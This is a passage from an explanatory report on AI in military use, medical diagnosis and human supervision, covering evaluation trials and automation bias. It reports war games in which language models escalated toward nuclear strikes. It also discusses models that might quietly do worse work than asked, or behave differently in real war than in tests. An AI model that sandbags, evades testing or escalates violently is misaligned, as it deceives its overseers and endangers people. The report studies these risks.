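Better models would reduce these errors, but they would increase the danger Anthropic fears most, because accurate mass surveillance gives a government more power than inaccurate surveillance. The surveillance limit is therefore a political judgement, whereas the weapons limit is mostly a technical one. Companies are entitled to make political judgements about what they sell, but citizens can't depend on them for protection, since Anthropic could drop the limit as freely as it adopted it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,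 Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) also reports close military ties with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, citing contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain.

### The case for binding international limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to make the rules together. It has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The treaty would also limit other autonomous weapons' targets, how long and how widely they operate, and their use near civilians. A treaty would bind a state whichever company supplied it. It would also weaken the argument that a country must build such weapons because its rivals will.

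Opponents reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that precise autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than tired, frightened soldiers do. A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. This seems the stronger objection, though states have agreed to ban other weapons that are hard to count, such as biological ones.

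States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Negotiators had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. In the UN General Assembly, a majority suffices, but resolutions of this kind aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 states backed a resolution there that called for more consultations, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a follow-up resolution a year later.

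### What war games with language models have found

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models as advisers in simulated crises. Each model played all eight leaders in a world of imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The three scenarios opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers scored how violent the choices were. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent choices came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

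In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Offering players increasingly severe military options, up to nuclear attack, encourages them to escalate, and a model may be imitating the thrillers and strategy books in its training data. Rivera's experiment had no human players for comparison, but Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models play the same game. The people and the models broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed on particular actions. The models also played much the same way whether the researchers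 described their characters as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious defect in a tool for predicting what an enemy will do.

Developers have since replaced all these models. The experiments give good reason not to let a language model decide whether to escalate, and some reason to test how its advice changes with the wording of a question. They provide almost no evidence about whether a drone can recognise a tank.

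### Failures of military decision aids

Evidence about recognising targets comes from older and simpler systems. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Patriot had been in service for years, but many friendly aircraft were now flying near it.

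A US Air Force general described a similar problem in 2021. An experimental program had learned to find one kind of missile in images taken at an angle. When testers gave it images from a different sensor, taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence score was 90%. Trusting that score would have left an officer worse off than having no score.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's AI system. In snow, its accuracy fell below 30%. The Pentagon has changed Maven a great deal since then, so these figures don't establish how well it performs now, but they show that its accuracy can be measured and can depend heavily on the weather.

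Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said a check of a sample had found about 10% of these labels wrong, which would mean about 3,700 errors if the rate held for all 37,000. They also described approving names in about 20 seconds each. The military denied that the program was a list of people to attack and said analysts examined each target independently.

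Each of these systems performed much worse, or allegedly did, when the work differed from what its designers had prepared for or when its mistakes were repeated across thousands of people. This pattern supports Anthropic's caution about autonomous weapons. But human crews also shoot down friendly aircraft, so the record can't establish that machines are worse in general.

### Whose intention the system should follow

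Defining alignment by what designers, users and the law intend works well enough when they roughly agree. But suppose an officer tells a model to identify everyone who attended a protest, using phone records the government has bought. The maker has forbidden such work, and lawyers disagree about whether it is legal.

If the model always follows the officer, it removes a safeguard that armies have long relied on. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a large crime usually needs many people to cooperate. If the model follows the maker, a few executives can influence military operations through training, perhaps without telling anyone. The model could follow the law instead, but the law here is unclear, so the model would have to act as judge. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent in the simulated company closure, which makes giving a model that role unattractive.

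A workable arrangement would give each party a different part of the decision. The law sets the outer limit, and commanders decide what to do within it. The maker discloses before the sale what its model isn't fit for or won't do, and the military can buy something else. When the model reaches a limit, it refuses openly and leaves the work undamaged, so an officer can give the job to a person. Government lawyers resolve unclear cases, and courts and legislators check the lawyers.

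If the maker's limits were known in advance, commanders could plan around them, which would address the Pentagon's fear of unexpected shutdowns. The maker could also keep its principles, though it would lose the contract. This is roughly what Amodei proposed when he offered to help the Pentagon leave. But the arrangement fails if the government can punish a supplier for declining, as Henderson warned, or if every supplier gives in. It also assumes that the government obeys its courts. In a country where it doesn't, the maker's refusal might be the only remaining check on the government.

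### What would settle the factual questions

The two sides could resolve some of their disagreement by testing. The military could test whether a model can choose targets by running field trials with decoys, bad weather, jammed signals and actors playing civilians, and putting human crews through the same trials. Congress or senior officials would first have to decide how many wrongful attacks are tolerable, which would determine how many trials to run.

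Unexpected refusals are easier to measure. The Pentagon could give each new version of a model several thousand realistic, lawful orders and count how often the model refuses or quietly does a worse job. If it refused 12 out of 3,000, commanders would know the refusal rate, 0.4%, and which orders to give to someone else. Independent engineers could also check whether a supplier has any way into a running system, so that judges wouldn't be left to compare sworn statements.

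Such tests could still miss a model that behaves differently in a real war, because a simulated battle is easier to recognise than most tests. The Pentagon could get closer to real conditions by running a model silently alongside human staff during real operations and comparing its choices with theirs. But this would show little about how the model acts once its choices take effect.

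## Whether tests predict how medical AI performs with patients

Medical researchers can test AI more thoroughly than the Pentagon can, because they can let a system influence real decisions under controlled conditions and then see what happens to the patients. They have done this with several kinds of medical AI. Patients in breast screening did about as well as earlier tests had suggested, but the earlier tests of chatbots for the public were badly misleading.

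### From benchmark to routine use

Suppose a hospital is considering the software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks. They make products easy to compare, but someone has already chosen what information each case contains. Better benchmarks at least avoid multiple-choice questions. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated free-text answers to 507 written cases without knowing whether each answer came from a model or a Kenyan clinician. They judged safety and communication as well as accuracy. A written case still can't show what happens if the patient forgets to mention a symptom.

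The hospital could next run the software on last year's scans, which include blurred images and unusual patients. This would show how well the software separates bleeds from healthy brains in people the hospital has already treated. But old records contain traces of what doctors suspected. Software that learns to recognise those traces can appear to predict an illness when it is only detecting a doctor's suspicion.

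Silent running, or shadow deployment, removes some of this advantage, because the software has to read each new scan as it arrives. The hospital learns how many alarms to expect each day and how often the software fails to read a scan, but not whether a radiologist would act on an alarm at 3 a.m. or whether acting sooner would help the patient.

A randomised trial can answer those questions. Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the software, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the software. Choosing what to measure is difficult. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that clearly depend on the model, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, and outcomes that matter more but have many other causes, such as death. Most trials are also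 too small to detect rare harms.

Routine use covers far more patients, but usually without a comparison group. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs the software, the reason might be a new surgeon. Routine use does show whether people use the tool at all. Clinicians at a Kenyan clinic network used an early version of a language model tool in 47% of visits over three months of 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. In the first month, the share ranged from 29% to 54% across clinics.

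### The same tool in two clinics

Even accurate test results for a medical AI tool can mislead a clinic whose patients differ from those in the test. Suppose a tool flags 90% of people who have an illness (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 10% are ill | Clinic where 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
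| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | About 8% |
| Ill patients among those cleared | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

A doctor at the first clinic should take every alarm seriously, but at the second, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, so treating each one as a diagnosis would harm many healthy people. The second doctor can rely more on the tool's negative results, since only about one in 900 patients who receive one is ill. The calculation assumes that the tool's sensitivity is the same in both clinics. Where an illness is rare, patients often come in earlier with milder signs, so the tool may miss more of them.

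These figures are close to those of a real product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which software checked 900 people for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing its readings. The software had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. A much larger share of its alarms would be correct at a clinic for people with long-standing diabetes than at a surgery that screens the newly diagnosed. In both places, the main harm of a false alarm is an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor, so a tool that raises many false alarms can still be worth having.

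### Breast screening

Fewer than 1% of women at a typical screening have breast cancer, so a tool with 90% specificity would recall about 100 healthy women in every 1,000. Sweden's screening programme recalls far fewer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored the mammograms of half the women and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read the others in that group.

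*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them or could not yet detect them.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
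| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arm's rate of interval cancers had to be less than 20% higher than the control arm's. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI narrowly met that requirement.

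It is less certain that the women were healthier as a result. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI support led to roughly 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary surgery and drugs. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the question, because the researchers calculated it as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one.

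*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues more confidently that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm also tend to be small. As Sánchez notes, MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

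*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers ordinary practice in the German programme, where detection also rose with AI, by 18% according to the European panel. Because the study didn't assign women at random, some of the rise could have come from differences between the women or the radiologists.

Another Swedish trial used the software to pick out women whose mammograms looked clear but whose images suggested a high risk of cancer, and researchers offered some of them an MRI scan. Jeff Hall, in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (2026), reports the results for 1,315 women over 27 months. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings, had grown beyond 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the groups were about the same size,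 that means roughly three women against 17. This is good evidence that women chosen by this software benefit from MRI. The trial didn't directly test whether the software chooses better than another method, because the software chose the women in both groups.

The evidence for colonoscopy is similar. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients that tested software that highlights possible polyps during the procedure. With the software, doctors found at least one polyp of the kind that can become cancerous in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional polyps were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

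### A language model beside the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red one that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

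*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where officers had it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The researchers also had a newer OpenAI model grade the same kind of records, and its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors. The gap between the model's grades and the doctors' is a reason for caution about the FDA's idea of using language models as graders.

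In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't improving, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance.

A randomised trial has since tested an almost identical tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial is weak evidence either way,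 because the AI group did slightly worse before the adjustment and better after it.

Officers with the tool did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, an expert panel judged 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool.

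Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which could well be why fewer errors didn't produce healthier patients. In the earlier study, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about 5.5% of visits. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most such errors can't have caused a failure that the researchers would have counted. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic. Agweyu and colleagues say that an adequate study of deaths and admissions might need more than 100,000 patients.

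### When the public asks a chatbot

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which about 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, so roughly one adult in eight may be using chatbots this way.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this use with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, imagined having it at home, named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

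Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. All the groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the model answered. The remaining loss, at least 34 points, occurred when participants failed to pick out the right suggestion.

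Much of the first loss comes from incomplete questions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important facts. One person described severe stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A doctor would have asked for those details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies all the facts leaves out this questioning, through which doctors do much of their diagnostic work.

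The second loss has more to do with confident error. A language model usually writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers can't easily tell them apart. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. Medical training helps, but doctors can still be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors used a model to assess skin conditions without knowing that some of its answers were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on some of the wrong answers.

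Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a human trial, would not have predicted these results. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. Simulated patients may be useful for finding faults cheaply, but they are a poor guide to how often real people will fail.

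The participants were acting, and someone in actual pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The models are also old now, and there seems to be no repeat of the trial with current ones. Later tests using cases that researchers wrote had mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports tests of newer chatbots on 50 high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

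A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, had more worrying results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of impending respiratory failure it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. When the description included relatives who played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases often changed, usually towards less urgent care. The 960 responses came from variations on 60 cases, so the 52% is based on far fewer independent emergencies than the total suggests. Clinicians also wrote complete descriptions for the test, whereas ordinary users would probably leave things out.

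### New hospitals, new versions and recalls

A tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in an external test than its developer, Epic, had reported. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the tool through Epic's records software. Researchers commonly measure such tools by the probability that a patient who develops the illness gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

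Epic's sepsis tool raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Later research at Michigan suggested that the tool relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Before those signs appeared, its predictions were close to chance. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients.

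Mammography software performs much better, but its results also vary between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined many studies and found an average of 0.89 on the same scale, but the result in a new screening programme would probably fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. Different makes of machine produce different images, and women in one region may be older or have denser breasts. A programme could therefore get mediocre results from software with an excellent published average.

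Updates cause a similar problem within one hospital. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with 2.1 on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening without the software, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that installs version 2.1 probably gets a better tool than the one in the trial, but the trial's figures for missed cancers don't describe it exactly.

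Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported testing on patients. Devices usually reach the American market through comparison with an existing product, and these findings fit the suspicion that this route lets through faults that a clinical study would have caught.

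But the other 94% aren't necessarily safe. A company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault, and missed diagnoses often go unnoticed. Some recalls also involve ordinary faults in a scanner rather than in the AI it contains. The FDA's records don't include how many patients each device has assessed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of recalls.

### Which uses the evidence supports

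Breast screening programmes have good reason to use AI to reduce the number of readings, provided that a radiologist still reads every mammogram and the programme first tests the software on its own images. Doctors can also reasonably use AI to find polyps. Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease seems justified where a specialist examines everyone the software flags. In each case the software has a narrow task, and researchers tested it with the people and procedures used in practice.

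A tool like AI Consult is a reasonable extra check for clinicians in a well-run clinic, because it is cheap, improves their plans and did no detectable harm in the trial. A health ministry shouldn't yet expect it to make patients healthier, and the benefit could shrink if clinicians lose some of their skill after years of using it.

The evidence doesn't support relying on a chatbot to decide whether a symptom needs urgent care. Nor does it support sending people back to search engines, because the comparison group in the British trial chose no better. The sensible course for someone with worrying symptoms is to get help after a chatbot's warning, but not to stay at home because of its reassurance.

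Trials with real patients would give better evidence about chatbots. A telephone health service could randomly give some callers a current chatbot before they speak to a nurse, record where all callers intend to go for care, and have the nurse assess them straight afterwards. If callers without the chatbot overlook 10% of emergencies and callers with it overlook 5%, researchers would need about 430 emergencies in each group to detect the difference. If one caller in 50 has an emergency, the trial would need around 43,000 callers in total. That is a large trial, but far more people already ask chatbots such questions.

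Trials of tools that assist clinicians could enroll fewer people if they studied sicker patients, for whom treatment fails more often. If treatment fails for 2% of patients and the tool prevents a quarter of those failures, a trial needs roughly 10,800 patients in each group to detect the benefit. If treatment fails for 10%, about 2,000 in each group are enough. Both numbers would have to be larger to allow for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

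England has begun recruiting for EDITH, a breast screening trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). All the women at a clinic on a given day will be randomly assigned to the same method, which will be standard reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that sorts mammograms for one or two readers. Under the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The researchers will use products from several companies, compare results by age, ethnicity and breast density, and count interval cancers over the following three years. They also plan to work out how the health service should monitor the software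 after a national launch.

Hospitals needn't wait for that. Each hospital could test every new version of the software on its own past scans before switching to it. For each version, the hospital could also publish how many patients the software assessed, how many of its alarms were correct, and how many of the patients it cleared were later found to be ill. With those figures from enough hospitals, regulators could calculate the failure rates that they can't get from recalls.

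## Whether human supervision catches AI errors

In AI-supported breast screening, the radiologist can protect patients from the software's mistakes only by noticing them. Banks, armed forces and public agencies also depend on people to notice AI errors, because the rules in nearly every sector ultimately rely on a responsible person.

Lawmakers have practical reasons for this. A court can question a doctor and an army can discipline an officer, but neither can do anything comparable to software. A person may also know something about a case that nobody told the system. European data protection law lets people demand human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such oversight as the safeguard every regime relies on. In defence, nearly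 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to judge its output, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Supervisors can have very different jobs. A person *in* the loop approves each action before it takes effect, for example when a loan officer signs every refusal. A person *on* the loop watches the system run and can stop it, as a trader can with a kill switch. A person *over* the loop sets the system's goals and reviews its results afterwards.

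Requiring human approval before each action gives the most protection against irreversible acts, such as a missile strike, but it limits the system to the speed at which people can read. Watching the system as it runs helps only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. Later review comes too late for the first victims, but it can reveal patterns that someone approving single cases would miss, such as refusals falling mainly on one group.

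### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 lending decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. A reviewer who checks every decision in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, eight wrong decisions still go through each day.

At 100,000 decisions a day and the same rates, 800 of the 2,000 errors would get through, and the bank would need 100 reviewers working at the same pace. A single reviewer would have less than a third of a second per decision and would miss nearly all the errors. Agents may take many more actions than this, and the Bank of England already doubts that people can approve them all.

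Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If the first reviewer wrongly reverses 1% of the 980 correct ones, that adds about ten errors to the eight the reviewer missed. The bank ends the day with about 18 errors instead of 20, a small improvement for the cost of a salary.

Clinicians did much better than this in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, though mostly by accepting the AI's corrections. They diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases, so they added little by overruling it.

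Supervision can get worse as the software improves. If the bank's error rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer sees about 500 correct decisions for every wrong one and may stop looking closely. If the reviewer then catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, the bank misses 1.6 errors a day. That is far fewer than before, but twice as many as the bank would expect if it still assumed a 60% catch rate. The loss of attention can even outweigh the improvement in the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

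### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment on flight tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with assessments that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was roughly 80% when the assessment was right and between 20% and 45% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong.

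Training doesn't reliably stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

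The effect of the errors was probably larger than the average drop. If they affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did may have been larger still. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than they were unaided.

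Doctors can also fail to learn from evidence that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors each decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered.

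The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Following the labels this way produced misleading evidence that the labels were right, because at those treatment rates about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover, compared with about 14 of 30 in the second. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct answer was 50 for both. A bank could make the same mistake if it refused everyone its software rejected, because it would never find out which of them would have repaid.

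### Supervisors in national security

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden plane. After answering, most received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

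People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest. Because changing an answer is sometimes right, the figures measure willingness to follow advice more directly than error.

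Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. In the easier rounds where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in 44% and 45% of rounds.

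This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, although it can't isolate the effect of their training. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public, which is about as good as guessing. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but cadets may differ from civilians in other ways.

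Rejecting a system's correct output can be as deadly as accepting an incorrect one. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to form a judgement. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think early accounts of Israeli officers approving targets from the Lavender program in seconds were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving officers more time wouldn't have fixed the main problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, also reports that research on time pressure is inconsistent and that the effect may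 depend on the task.

Extra time is of little use to a reviewer without independent information. A loan officer who sees only the software's summary can't discover that it left out a second income. The officer needs the payslips and enough skill to read them. People defer more to AI when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and an explanation from the AI sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

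The officer also needs authority to change the decision, and a reason to use it. If a manager counts only the cases cleared each hour, disagreeing with the AI slows the officer down, while a wrongly approved refusal may never be discovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants who checked an AI's labels corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer.

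In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified imaginary tissue samples with a fallible AI, and a warning about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. The effect may be weaker for a loan officer who has clicked past the same warning every morning for a year, because the students had just read theirs.

Some supervisors catch most of the errors. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They usually identified these when supervising the AI, and the cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists were working in their own field, where they could recognise a claim that didn't fit the patient's results.

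### Whether supervisors lose their skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers leave people to take over when an automated system fails, but automation deprives those people of the practice they need to do it.

Polish researchers reported possible evidence in 2025 that using AI may weaken doctors' own skills. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced polyp-detection software and some after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous polyp fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data were compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have contributed, as Science Media Centre Spain reported in *The use of AI may lead to a loss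 of skills* (2025). For example, patients or workloads could have changed at the same time.

A Norwegian trial found no overall drop in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of procedures before using AI and 30.0% afterwards. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last.

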